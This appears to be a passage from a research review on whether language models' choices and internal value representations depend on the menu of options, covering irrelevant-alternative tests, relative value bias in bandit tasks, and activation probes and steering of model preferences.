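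Real purchases show a much smaller shift. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They took pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one better rated, and compared how often customers chose each when different other wines were available. The log-odds shifted 0.08 nats towards the cheaper wine when it dominated the average of the other wines, and 0.04 nats towards the better-rated wine when that one did, equivalent to two percentage points and one percentage point from an even split. The effect was much weaker among frequent wine buyers. Devine and colleagues inferred each menu from what customers bought in the same store that day, so it omits wines that nobody bought, which would be the purest decoys. Their estimate may therefore be too low,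 but it suggests that a gain as large as GPT-4's 38 points would be unusual in people.

### A preregistered test of irrelevant alternatives

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) with 299,463 calls to Jev. Jev is a commercial decision model that receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before taking any measurements.

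The tasks were to label the intent of customer messages, using sets of 77 and 150 labels, and the topic of news stories. Every text had a right answer, so the probabilities reflect how well a label fits rather than how favourable an outcome is. The study therefore tests how a model's scores depend on the available options, and tests value normalization only indirectly.

For each text, the researchers paired the right label with the wrong label that Jev had found most plausible in an earlier run. They measured

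L = ln((P(right) + 0.005) / (P(wrong) + 0.005)),

where the small constant avoids dividing by zero, since Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01. They then added a third label and calculated the change, ΔL. The main results cover the 647 texts on which both original labels had at least 5%, about a quarter of the total.

Jev gives slightly different answers to identical calls, and this noise alone would make ΔL differ from zero. The researchers therefore ran every menu twice and subtracted the noise:

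y = ΔL² − (n_3² + n_2²)/2.

n_3 is the difference between the two runs of the three-option menu, and n_2 is the same difference for the two-option menu. If ΔL is 0.25 and n_3 and n_2 are both 0.15, y is 0.0625 − 0.0225 = 0.04, which corresponds to a true shift of 0.20 nats. Averaging y over texts and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square (RMS) shift, which measures the typical size of the shift regardless of direction.

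The table gives the results for the two sets of customer messages. The share in the second column is for banking messages. The average shift is measured with the added label listed last, and a positive value means a shift towards the right label.

| Added label | Share it receives | RMS shift (nats) | Average shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.1% | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
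| Random, from the same set | 0.1% | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the right label | 1.0% | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 1.3% | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 10.4% | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

Every kind of added label moved the odds by more than the noise, which was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. A shift of 0.3 nats turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.63 or 0.76. Such a shift seldom changes the top answer, and over all the banking messages, an added label other than a paraphrase changed it 5–6% of the time. But the shift matters to anyone who acts only when a probability passes a threshold, or who compares probabilities from different lists of labels.

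The direction of the shift suggests a similarity effect rather than attraction. A label that resembled the wrong answer took probability from it, which moved the odds towards the right answer, whereas attraction would have moved them towards the wrong one. A label that resembled the right answer caused no detectable harm. However, these labels were not decoys in Huber and colleagues' sense, because they had no attributes on which one option could dominate another. When the added label was listed first, the average shift rose to 0.18 nats for a label like the wrong answer and to 0.57 nats for a paraphrase.

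Two theories of choice predict different effects from adding a paraphrase of the wrong label. Under Luce's rule, a copy of the wrong label has the same strength as the original and takes probability from every option in proportion to its share, so the right label's probability would fall from 0.66 to 0.49. In Tversky's 1972 theory, elimination by aspects, people narrow their options by discarding those that lack some desirable feature. A copy has all the same features as the original, so the two would split the original's share equally and the right label would keep its probability. In Jev, the right label fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, close to Tversky's prediction. But the paraphrase received about a third of the pair's combined share, not the half that his theory predicts.

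This violation of IIA is sensible, as it was with the near-copy of the cheap beer. A model that followed Luce's rule here would assign a lower probability to the right answer just because the list contained redundant options.

The odds shifted more on longer menus. With unrelated labels as padding, the RMS shift was 0.26 nats on menus of four, 0.68 on menus of 32 and 1.02 on menus of 255. When as much of the padding as possible came from the same task, the shift reached 0.80 nats. Unrelated padding also lowered the odds of the right label, by 0.31 nats on average at 255 options, and reduced accuracy over all texts from 85.3% to 81.4%.

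By contrast, adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call changed the average probability by less than 0.0006, which suggests that the cause is the options offered and not the extra text. The evidence would be stronger if it were clear that Jev reads all the questions together, because a system that processes each question separately would show no change in this test anyway.

### Scoring options separately

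Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two systems at opposite extremes. Kev-4B scores each option separately, so the other options can't influence that score, and then converts the scores to probabilities. The other system lists all the options in a prompt to Qwen3.5-4B, a base language model, and reads off the probability of each label. The accuracy figures are for texts where both original labels were plausible.

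| System | RMS shift from one added label (nats) | Accuracy, 2 options | Accuracy, 255 options (unrelated padding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, one option at a time | 0.01–0.03 | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, list in prompt | 0.70–1.10 | 54.9% | 49.7% |

Kev-4B comes close to satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and is slightly more accurate than Jev on menus of two, but it loses more accuracy on long lists. Its ranking of the original two labels barely changes, so almost all the loss must come from unrelated labels that outscore the right one. Jev appears to use the list to keep the scores of such labels low. The base model was far less stable than either, but it was also only a little better than chance on menus of two. Its large shifts may reflect its inability to do the task more than how language models behave in general.

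Jev can also score options separately if the caller asks a yes/no question about each one. Adding a label then never moved the ratio between two "yes" probabilities by more than 0.02 nats. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% using separate questions and 84.9% using the list. Comparing the options with each other evidently helps Jev find the right one. Rajput and colleagues recommend the list for picking an answer and separate questions for scores to be compared across lists.

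### Longer menus in an open model

Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on the open decision model Laya. They built nested menus, in which each longer list contains all the shorter ones, and tracked the gap between the raw logits of the right option and one randomly chosen rival. Each doubling of the number of options widened this gap by 0.24 to 0.54 nats in the released model, and by 0.80 to 2.07 nats in a version the researchers had trained further.

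The larger figures need converting, because that version divides its logits by 5 before the softmax. In the final log-odds, each doubling of the number of options adds 0.16 to 0.41 nats. The released model divides by 1.91 for two options but by 1.00 for six to ten, so its software sharpens choices when there are more options. On one task, the raw gap rose from 5.3 with two options to 6.0 with ten, but after division the log-odds rose from 2.8 to 6.0. An experimenter who saw only the final probabilities would attribute this increase to the network, although most of it comes from the preset divisors.

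Khan and colleagues also asked Laya to compare the right option with each rival separately. In 22% to 38% of its errors on the longest menus, Laya picked the right option in all of these comparisons. Dividing every option's value by the same number can't reverse a ranking, but the order of the options might. On the two tasks with 12 options, reshuffling the list alone changed 2% to 12% of answers, which is enough to account for many of these reversals.

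### Does divisive normalization fit?

Suppose Jev or Laya gives each label a single value, according to how well it fits the text, and applies divisive normalization. One label's lead over another should then shrink as the total value of the menu grows. A label with zero value adds nothing to the total, so it should not change the odds. Labels from unrelated subjects are as close to zero value as the experiment allows, and they still moved Jev's log-odds by 0.20 nats or more. A shift of this size does not by itself refute the theory, because an unrelated label could have a similar effect if its value were small but not zero. In the earlier example with values of 10, 8 and 2, the third option took under 0.1% of choices and still lowered the log-odds by 0.21 nats.

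The direction of the effect is harder to reconcile with normalization. Dividing by a shared term that grows with the menu can only shrink a lead, but adding unrelated and random labels slightly increased the right label's lead where it was already ahead. Rajput and colleagues treat this sharpening as exploratory because they had not predicted it. Laya's widening gaps are stronger evidence against such a divisor, since they appeared in both versions of the model and on every task in the comparison.

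The paraphrase result most clearly contradicts divisive normalization. Going by the average probabilities, the right label led by about 0.65 nats without the paraphrase and about 1.00 with it. If the two labels have similar values and the constant in the divisor is small, a copy of the wrong label increases the total by about half, which should cut the lead by a third, to 0.43. Changing the divisor's constant or exponent cannot account for the increase, because no shared divisor can widen the gap when the total rises. A shared divisor also cannot explain why a label resembling the wrong answer moved the odds by 0.10 nats and one resembling the right answer by 0.01, when the two received about the same share of probability.

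The results from Jev's long lists fit division better. The shift grows with the number of options, and unrelated padding eventually reduces the right label's average lead, as division predicts. The large RMS figures don't count against division either, because compression raises L wherever the wrong label is ahead and so would produce shifts in both directions. But padding from the same task moved the odds less than unrelated padding did, although it should have higher values and therefore compress them more. The average shift was also slightly positive with four and eight options and turned negative only at 16, whereas division predicts that the lead shrinks from the first added options.

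Range normalization of a single value also has trouble explaining these shifts. The first worthless label would stretch the range and sharply reduce the gap between two plausible labels. Adding more worthless labels would then change little, but Jev's shifts kept growing as the number of options rose to 255.

The similarity effect explains more of the results, since it predicts that a near-copy of the wrong answer will help the right one. This is a form of menu dependence, but it depends on the labels' meanings rather than their values. The similarity effect does not explain why unrelated labels change the odds, or why a long list of them lowers the odds of the right answer. Rajput and colleagues suggest that Jev encodes the whole list jointly, so that each option's score depends on the others. They inferred this from Jev's behaviour and did not test it inside the model.

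## Values that language models learn from rewards in the prompt

When an option comes with no description, the chooser has to learn its value from past rewards. Psychologists study this learning in two stages. Suppose you play slot machines that always appear in the same pairs. One pair pays about $15 and $18 a round, and another about $21 and $24. After many rounds, the experimenter offers new pairs, such as the $18 machine against the $21 machine, and usually stops showing the payoffs. If you have learned the average payoffs, you will choose the $21 machine. If you have learned only which machine was better in each pair, you may choose the $18 machine, because it was the better one in its pair and the $21 machine was the worse one in its own. This preference is called relative value bias.

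### How people learn values in fixed pairs

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues ran this kind of test on 60 people in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018), using symbols that won or lost money. In each winning pair, the better symbol paid out 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. The prize was €1 in one pair and 10 cents in the other, so the better 10-cent symbol earned an average of 7.5 cents a round and the worse €1 symbol earned 25 cents. When the symbols appeared in new pairs, people still picked the better 10-cent symbol 71% of the times it was available and the worse €1 symbol only 41%. They also picked a symbol that lost 2.5 cents on average more often than one that gained 2.5 cents.

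This could happen because people store rescaled values while they learn, or because they store accurate values and rescale them when they choose. Bavard and colleagues compared five models, including some of each kind. The best one stored a mixture of absolute and relative reward. The worst one rescaled at the moment of choice, dividing the difference between two learned values by their sum. The human bias therefore seems to arise mostly during learning.

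In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, Bavard and Palminteri tested which formula people use to normalize value. One option worth 50 points appeared in a pair with an option worth 14, and another worth 50 appeared in a group of three with options worth 14 and 32. Divisive normalization gives the 50-point option a value of 50/64 = 0.78 in the pair and 50/96 = 0.52 in the group of three, whereas range normalization gives it a value of 1 in both. When tested later, people liked the best options from the groups of three at least as much as those from the pairs, which contradicts divisive normalization.

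Range normalization did not fit perfectly either. It places an option worth 50 halfway between options worth 14 and 86, but people chose such middle options almost as rarely as the worst ones. Bavard and Palminteri improved the fit by raising the normalized value to a power (a power of 3 would turn 0.5 into 0.125). People also chose options worth 86 more often than options worth 50 that had been the best in their set, so they had kept some information about absolute value.

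Rats also show the bias found in people, according to an experiment described in INCIA's *Humans and Rats* (2026), a note from a neuroscience institute in Bordeaux.

### The same test for language models

*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) turned five of the human tasks into text. In each round, the prompt listed the payoffs from earlier rounds and the model chose which slot machine to play next. After 48 to 60 rounds of learning, the model chose between all possible pairs of machines and received no further payoffs. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B in the spring of 2024. Each model ran 30 times on each task with each of two prompts, for 1,200 runs in all. The neutral prompt listed what the machines had paid in each round, and the comparison prompt also stated how those payoffs compared.

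The comparisons raised the models' accuracy on choices within the original groups from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered it from 77.1% to 73.4% in the transfer test, which mixed the groups. People show a similar trade-off when a task makes outcomes easier to compare.

Hayes and colleagues measured the bias by counting how often a model chose a machine that had usually beaten its original rivals over one that had not. They compared this rate with that of an ideal chooser who always takes the machine with the higher average payoff. The table shows averages over the four models, and an asterisk marks a rate significantly above the ideal chooser's.

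| Payoffs in the task | Ideal chooser | Neutral prompt | Comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses of €0.10 or €1 | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6%* |
| 0 or 1 point | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7%* |
| About $12 to $39 | 62.5% | 72.1%* | 92.6%* |
| About $8 to $92 | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| $10 to $44 | 50.0% | 57.7%* | 72.1%* |

The third task has eight machines, with average payoffs that rise in steps of $3 from $15 to $36. Of the 28 possible pairs, 16 contain a former winner and a former loser. The former winner pays more in ten of these and less in six, so a model that always chose the better machine would choose the former winner 62.5% of the time. With the comparison prompt, the models chose the former winner 92.6% of the time. Even if they made no mistakes on the ten pairs where the former winner pays more, they must have chosen wrongly about 80% of the time on the other six. With the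 neutral prompt, the same calculation gives an error rate of at least 26% on those six pairs.

The neutral prompt is the better test of whether models rescale value by themselves, because the comparison prompt supplies the relative information. With the neutral prompt, the bias was significant in only two tasks. But the measure can miss a bias. Random errors can hide a real preference for former winners, because a model that chose at random would score 50%. And in the task with payoffs of up to $92, no pair set relative value against absolute value, so the models had almost no opportunity to exceed the ideal.

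Hayes and colleagues say that GPT-4 showed the strongest bias overall, and suggest that the bias may grow with capability up to a point. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-4 also had the highest transfer accuracy, 84.7%, and the measure of bias makes a consistent model look more biased than an erratic one. When the researchers fitted a learning model to the choices, the weight on relative value was about the same for all four language models.

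### Prompts that strengthen or remove the bias

A smaller pilot in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) shows how the bias depends on the difference in payoff between the two machines. It used the same eight average payoffs but only 20 rounds of learning. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the better-paying machine in the six conflicting pairs, grouped by how much more that machine paid.

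| Advantage of the former loser | Neutral prompt | Comparison prompt | Payoffs on separate lines | Expected payoffs estimated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 14% | 3% | 82% | 92% |
| $9 | 69% | 23% | 100% | 95% |
| $15 | 90% | 63% | 100% | 100% |

The bias almost disappeared when the prompt included an instruction to estimate what each machine would pay before choosing. Llama 2 70B also improved, from 50% to 84% on the pairs $3 apart. A similar instruction reduced the bias in people but didn't eliminate it. The models evidently could calculate the average payoffs from the record, but often didn't unless instructed to.

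Listing each payoff on its own line, without round numbers, also removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's bias but little of Llama 2's. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's bias came from comparing payoffs that shared a line. Asking the models to rate their feelings about each machine from 1 to 7 had little effect on their choices, and they rated the former winners higher.

### How much relative value it takes

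Hayes and colleagues explain the choices in the main study with a hybrid of absolute and relative value. Each payoff x has the subjective value

v(x) = (1 − w) x_abs + w x_rel.

Here x_abs is the payoff's position in the range of all payoffs so far, from 0 to 1, and x_rel is its position in the range of payoffs in that round. In a pair, x_rel is 1 for the higher payoff and 0 for the lower. The weight w runs from 0, for purely absolute value, to 1, for purely relative value. After each round, the learned value Q of each machine moves part of the way towards v:

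Q_new = Q + α(v(x) − Q),

where α is the learning rate. A softmax then turns the learned values into choice probabilities.

In the eight-machine task, payoffs run from about $12 to $39, a range of $27. The $18 machine nearly always beats its $15 rival, and the $21 machine nearly always loses to its $24 rival. Their learned values therefore settle close to

(1 − w)(6/27) + w for the $18 machine, and (1 − w)(9/27) for the $21 machine.

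The $18 machine overtakes the other when w > (1 − w)(3/27), which simplifies to w > 0.10. More generally, a former winner overtakes a former loser that pays D dollars more when w exceeds D/(27 + D). This threshold is 0.25 for a difference of $9 and about 0.36 for $15, so the $18 machine can overtake even the $33 one if w is high enough.

The pilot results for GPT-4 Turbo fit these thresholds. With the neutral prompt, it usually chose wrongly when the machines were $3 apart but not when the gap was larger, which implies a weight between about 0.10 and 0.25. With the comparison prompt, it also usually chose wrongly at $9 but not at $15, which implies a weight between about 0.25 and 0.36.

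In the main study, the fitted weight averaged 0.109 with the neutral prompt and 0.257 with the comparison prompt, across all tasks and models. If we apply these averages and the average fitted softmax slope of 11.1 to the eight machines, a model would choose the $18 machine over the $21 machine 53% of the time with the neutral prompt and 87% with the comparison prompt. But it would choose the $18 machine over the $33 machine only 15% of the time, even with the comparison prompt. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral, however, all strongly preferred the $18 machine to the $33 machine with that prompt. If the hybrid explains their choices, their weights in this task must have been above 0.36, well above the average.

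People vary even more. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (Hayes and Touchard, 2026) applied the same formula to 50 people in a very similar task. Relative value affected their test choices much more than average payoff did. The fitted weights formed two clusters, so an average weight would describe few people well. Most people relied on relative value, while a smaller group learned something closer to absolute value.

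The weights could reflect divisive normalization rather than range normalization. Hayes and colleagues fitted only the range version, and the two rules have similar effects when options come in pairs. Dividing each payoff by its pair's total gives the $18 machine a higher value (18/33 = 0.55) than the $21 machine (21/45 = 0.47), even though it pays less. Telling the two rules apart would require groups of different sizes, as in Bavard and Palminteri's experiment.

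### A wrong ranking without cycles

With a weight of 0.257, the hybrid model ranks the eight machines, from best to worst, as those paying $36, $30, $24, $33, $18, $27, $21 and $15. This ranking is clearly wrong, but it is transitive, so it cannot produce a cycle. A trader could get the model to swap the $33 machine for the $24 one, but could not use it as a money pump.

However, a language model does not carry learned values from one prompt to the next. It rereads the whole record for every choice, so a machine's value might differ from one pair to the next, whereas the hybrid model assumes that the value stays the same. Each run with eight machines covers all 28 pairs, and so all 56 sets of three, which means researchers could check the existing data for cycles. They would need to allow for the order in which the machines are listed, because the fitted models favoured the first-listed machine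 by 1.18 nats on average, enough to turn an even choice into odds of more than 3 to 1.

The ranking also depends on how the prompt presents the record. With a weight of 0.109, the $33 machine would rank above the $24 one. A model could therefore rank the machines consistently with each prompt and still reverse some preferences when the prompt changes.

### Confirmation bias and repetition

Confirmation bias can make a chooser overvalue former winners even if it doesn't encode relative value. Here, the bias means learning more from outcomes that support earlier choices, whether a good payoff from the chosen machine or a poor payoff from the rejected one. Hayes and colleagues allowed for this by fitting separate learning rates for confirming and disconfirming outcomes. With the neutral prompt, these averaged 0.49 and 0.16, respectively.

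This difference could explain the bias in the task with payoffs of 0 or 1 point. One machine there pays 40% of the time and has a rival that pays 10%, while another pays 60% and has a rival that pays 90%. Suppose the model always chooses the first machine in its pair and never the second. The first machine's value stops changing, on average, when its gains and losses balance:

0.4 × 0.49 × (1 − Q) = 0.6 × 0.16 × Q.

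The solution for the first machine is Q = 0.67. For the second machine the learning rates are swapped, and Q settles at 0.33. The machine that pays 40% of the time ends up with twice the value of the one that pays 60%, though neither value depends directly on the other machine's payoffs. Models with only absolute value fitted the choices in this task better.

Confirmation bias explains the results for the eight machines less well, because their payoffs vary by only about a dollar around their averages. The same learning rates would raise the $18 machine's value by roughly half a dollar and lower the $21 machine's by about as much, so the $21 machine would still have the higher value. Relative encoding, or something equivalent, explains these results better. In four of the five tasks, models with relative encoding gave the best fit more often than models without it.

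Habit is another possible explanation. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) proposes that people learn absolute values but also become more likely to choose an option each time they choose it. They would then favour a former winner because they picked it many times during learning. In one experiment, two options each paid 70% of the time. The first was paired with an option that paid 50% of the time, and the second with one that paid 40%. Relative value favours the second option, because its alternative was worse. But when people saw the first pair 50 times and the second only 30 times, 71% preferred the first option. When other groups saw both pairs equally often, 73% preferred the second.

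Wagner and colleagues fitted their model to 15 human datasets, including those of Bavard and colleagues, and it outperformed the normalization models in nearly all of them. Simple relative learning fitted one task better, although it wrongly predicted that people would be indifferent in the test. In another task, the best model included an internal reward for choosing the best option available. The experiment with unequal repetition does not completely isolate habit, because people chose from the first pair more often and also saw more of its payoffs. It is still strong evidence that relative value alone does not explain human choices in these tasks.

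Habit can't explain the bias in the language-model pilot. Each prompt was a separate interaction that listed what both machines had paid in each round but not which one the model had chosen, so the model had no record of its choices to repeat. If Wagner and colleagues are right about people, the human bias and the language-model bias may have different causes.

The missing record of choices also raises doubts about whether language models show confirmation bias. A model that cannot see its earlier choices has no direct way to favour outcomes that support them. The 2025 study also describes its neutral prompt as a list of outcomes. If that prompt omitted the choices too, the unequal learning rates probably reflect something other than confirmation bias, such as extra weight on good payoffs from whichever machine had paid better so far.

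An internal reward for success, which Molinaro and Collins propose in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023), is harder to rule out. In one human dataset, this model fit best for nearly half of the participants, and range adaptation fit best for slightly more than half. Hayes and colleagues dismiss it for language models because these have no goals of their own. But when both payoffs are visible and one is always higher, a reward of 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the other is identical to x_rel, so the two theories make the same predictions whether or not the models have goals. Groups of three options could distinguish the theories, because range normalization gives a middle payoff partial credit and the internal reward gives it none.

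A language model might also rely too heavily on the latest round. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash 100 rounds of choice between two options. On average, the models chose whichever option had paid more in the previous round 78% to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people. This habit alone would not make a model prefer the $18 machine, because the $21 machine's latest payoff would almost always be higher. The model could come to prefer the $18 machine if it recalled only which machine had won its last round, but that would be another form of relative value.

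### Relative value inside Gemma-7B

The four models in the main study had been further trained to chat or follow instructions. To see whether this training was necessary for the bias, Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma-7B, a Google model trained only to continue text. In the eight-machine task with the comparison prompt, it chose the former winner 91% of the time, while the ideal rate was 62.5%. With the neutral prompt, it did so 61% of the time, but it had also learned little about which machines were better.

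The researchers then looked for relative value in the network's activations. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes how they recorded all 3,072 units of the final layer at the last token before the answer, for 2,800 test choices with each prompt. For each unit, they used a linear regression to predict the activation from the differences in average payoff and relative value between the first-listed and second-listed machines. If the $18 machine was listed first and the $27 machine second, the difference in payoff was (18 − 27)/21 = −0.43 and the difference in relative value was 1, because the $18 machine had won its pair and the $27 machine had lost.

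| Units with a significant effect of | Neutral prompt | Comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Relative value | 3% | 72% |
| Absolute value | 19% | 2% |

The change is large and matches the change in behaviour, but it does not show that the network computes normalized values and uses them to choose. The final layer at this position feeds directly into the choice of the next token. If the model is about to name the machine with the higher relative value, units that encode whether it will name the first or second machine will also correlate with relative value. Adding the model's choice to the regression would help distinguish units that encode value from units that encode the choice.

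The regression also used only differences between two machines, so it cannot show whether the value of either one had changed. Relative value was either 1 or 0, so the result is consistent with range normalization, a count of past wins, or a memory of the words "more" and "less" in the comparison prompt. The share of significant units is a poor measure of how strongly the network represents relative value, because a single signal spread across the layer could affect most of its units. Researchers would need steering experiments to find out whether the signal influences choice.

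### Newer and reasoning models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the paired slot-machine test on models released since 2024, or on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The pilot suggests that reasoning models would do better. GPT-4 Turbo made few mistakes once it had estimated the expected payoffs, and a reasoning model would probably calculate them from the record without being asked.

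*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides indirect support. Models were given risky choices described either by explicit probabilities or by a history of outcomes. Reasoning models behaved much the same in both cases and came closer to rational choice, whereas conversational models behaved very differently when given a history. Comparisons between paired open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause of this difference.

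Reasoning does not reduce every bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones on 30 items that test for common human biases. The reasoning models were no less biased in any of the four model families. Those items did not involve learning from rewards, though, and a model that reasons in writing should be able to average a column of payoffs.

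Even a model that averages rewards correctly may judge them on its own scale. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that language models try out alternatives much more when rewards are negative than when they are positive, and that the names of the options affect their choices even when the names are irrelevant. The paper suggests that models judge rewards against a scale they expect from their training. They would then be scaling rewards by past experience, but that experience would come from the training text instead of the rewards in the prompt.

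## What probes of value in model activations show

Choices alone can't show how a language model represents value, so several groups have trained probes to read value from activations. They use "value" to mean at least three things, which are how much the model favours an option, how likely its current attempt is to succeed, and how pleasant or good a text is. These can differ, since a model might favour writing a sad poem over a cheerful one, expect to write it badly, and represent the result as unpleasant. Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that experiments on pleasure and pain in language models don't adequately separate these states from preferences and from beliefs about what is good. How much the model favours an option matters most for normalization, because it bears directly on which option the model picks from a menu.

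### How much the model favours an option

The most thorough search for this kind of value is *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues. They gave two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and had them choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers used these choices to fit a utility to each task. They then showed the model each task alone and trained a linear probe to predict its utility from the activations at the end of the prompt, at layer 32 in Gemma. They used 4,000 tasks to train the probe, 1,000 to tune it and the other 1,000 to test it.

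The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities of the test tasks at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers tested the probe on a topic left out of its training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87, so the probe had learned more than which topics the model prefers. They also trained a probe on a text encoder, a separate model that converts text into numbers summarising its content. That probe predicted the utilities less well, especially on new topics.

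The probe's reading for a task can change when the model's preferences do. When the prompt told a model that it loved or hated a subject such as cheese, changes in the probe's readings for tasks on that subject correlated at 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In a stricter test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the model a new interest. The probe ranked the task matching that interest first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

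In a test with a cruel persona, the researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites and inserted a reply that fulfilled each one. Under Gemma's default persona, the probe's average reading was 4.52 lower for the harmful versions than for the harmless ones. Under the cruel persona, it was 1.15 higher. The text encoder's reading was lower for the harmful versions under both personas, by 3.23 under the default and 1.01 under the cruel one, so the content of the conversation does not easily explain the reversal. But the reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the inserted reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the request in both models, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign. The encoder's gap also shrank, so shrinkage alone is weak evidence that the probe follows the model's own evaluation.

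Probes transferred partly between personas. A probe trained on the default persona predicted the cruel persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two personas' utilities correlated at −0.15. The probe therefore did better than copying the default preferences would have, but it explained only about 6% of the variance. Across pairs of the other personas, a probe's predictions correlated on average at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona it was tested on and at 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. Transfer nearly disappeared when the researchers trained a sadistic persona into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in the prompt.

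Steering experiments provide evidence that the probe's direction causally affects choices. Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. At layer 23 of Gemma, the probability of choosing the first of these tasks ranged from about 0.01 at the most negative steering strength to about 0.99 at the most positive. The added vector was at most 6% of the average size of the activations, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. The probe's direction also steered six other personas, moving the probability from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average.

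Two further results complicate this evidence:

- Steering barely worked in Qwen, where the probe was more accurate. In a pilot with ten pairs, the largest swing at a strength similar to Gemma's was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering raised it to no more than 17.
- Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged. Removing a random direction changed more of them, leaving 75% to 96% the same.

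The direction can therefore change Gemma's choices, but Gemma can choose without it. The researchers think many other directions also contribute. They allow that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activations to matter, but this explanation fits poorly with the effect of removing a random direction. If the information is spread across many directions, replacing the value reading along one of them might not change the choice, even if the network normalizes value.

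None of these results shows whether an option's value depends on the other options present. The researchers trained the probe on tasks that the model read one at a time, and each utility is a single number summarising choices against many tasks. A probe could also predict utilities well in a network that normalizes by division, because with one option present the divisive formula gives v/(s + v), which still rises with v.

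Dependence on persona differs from dependence on the menu. Someone who prefers coffee at breakfast and tea at dinner satisfies IIA if adding juice leaves the odds between them unchanged at each meal. The persona results still show that a probe's reading can respond to context while the task stays the same. But a probe that partly reproduces the preferences of its training persona might also partly reproduce the values it reads for tasks presented alone, and so understate any effect of the menu.

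One steering result gives indirect evidence on whether the model rescales a task's value to the options offered. When the researchers steered only one task in a pair of harmless ones, lowering its value could make Gemma reject it every time, but raising its value hardly made Gemma choose it more often. In pairs of harmful tasks, raising and lowering had similar effects. If the network kept only each task's position within its pair, as range normalization does, both kinds of pairs should respond alike. The difference suggests that the model retains some information about absolute value when it compares tasks. Gilg and colleagues suggest that harmless tasks are near a ceiling, since the model already values most of them highly. This evidence is weak because harmful and harmless tasks differ in many other ways.

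The experiments also show that a test of normalization can more safely look for each task's separate value at the task's own tokens than at the end of the prompt. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the activations at the token that closes the prompt with those from the same pair of tasks in the opposite order. This flipped Gemma's choice in 57% of cases. Replacing them at a single layer worked more than half the time in layers 28 to 34 and almost never from layer 35 on. Steering at the tasks' own tokens worked best earlier, in layers 17 to 26. Gemma therefore seems to have stored a choice by the end of the prompt, so a probe there could detect which option Gemma chose rather than which one it values more.

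### How well the current attempt is going

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from it. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for this quantity in Qwen3-8B. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. For the first paragraph after the player had discovered the rule, they averaged the activations before and after the token that satisfied it. The value axis is the average after that token minus the average before it.

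At layer 21, the axis distinguished text before the rule was met from text after it, with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 rules that the researchers had not used to build it. An AUROC is the probability that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The axis also worked on unrelated tasks. When Qwen solved competition mathematics problems, readings were lower in solutions where it backtracked, and they dropped just before it backtracked.

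Steering towards high value made backtracking less common, and steering towards low value made it more common. High-value steering also made Qwen more likely to answer "yes" when asked if a partial solution would turn out correct, and less likely to when asked if it would turn out incorrect, so the steering was not simply making it say "yes" more often.

Another experiment separates expected success from the appeal of an option. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of Qwen to pick one preferred word from lists of four or five, such as "dolphin / broccoli / bolt cutter / accordion". In the model's answer, the preferred word had the highest reading on the value axis in 36% of trials after training, up from 21% before. In the list, the share rose only from 19% to 20% in the ten versions they checked. Steering the word in the list along this axis didn't make the model choose it more often.

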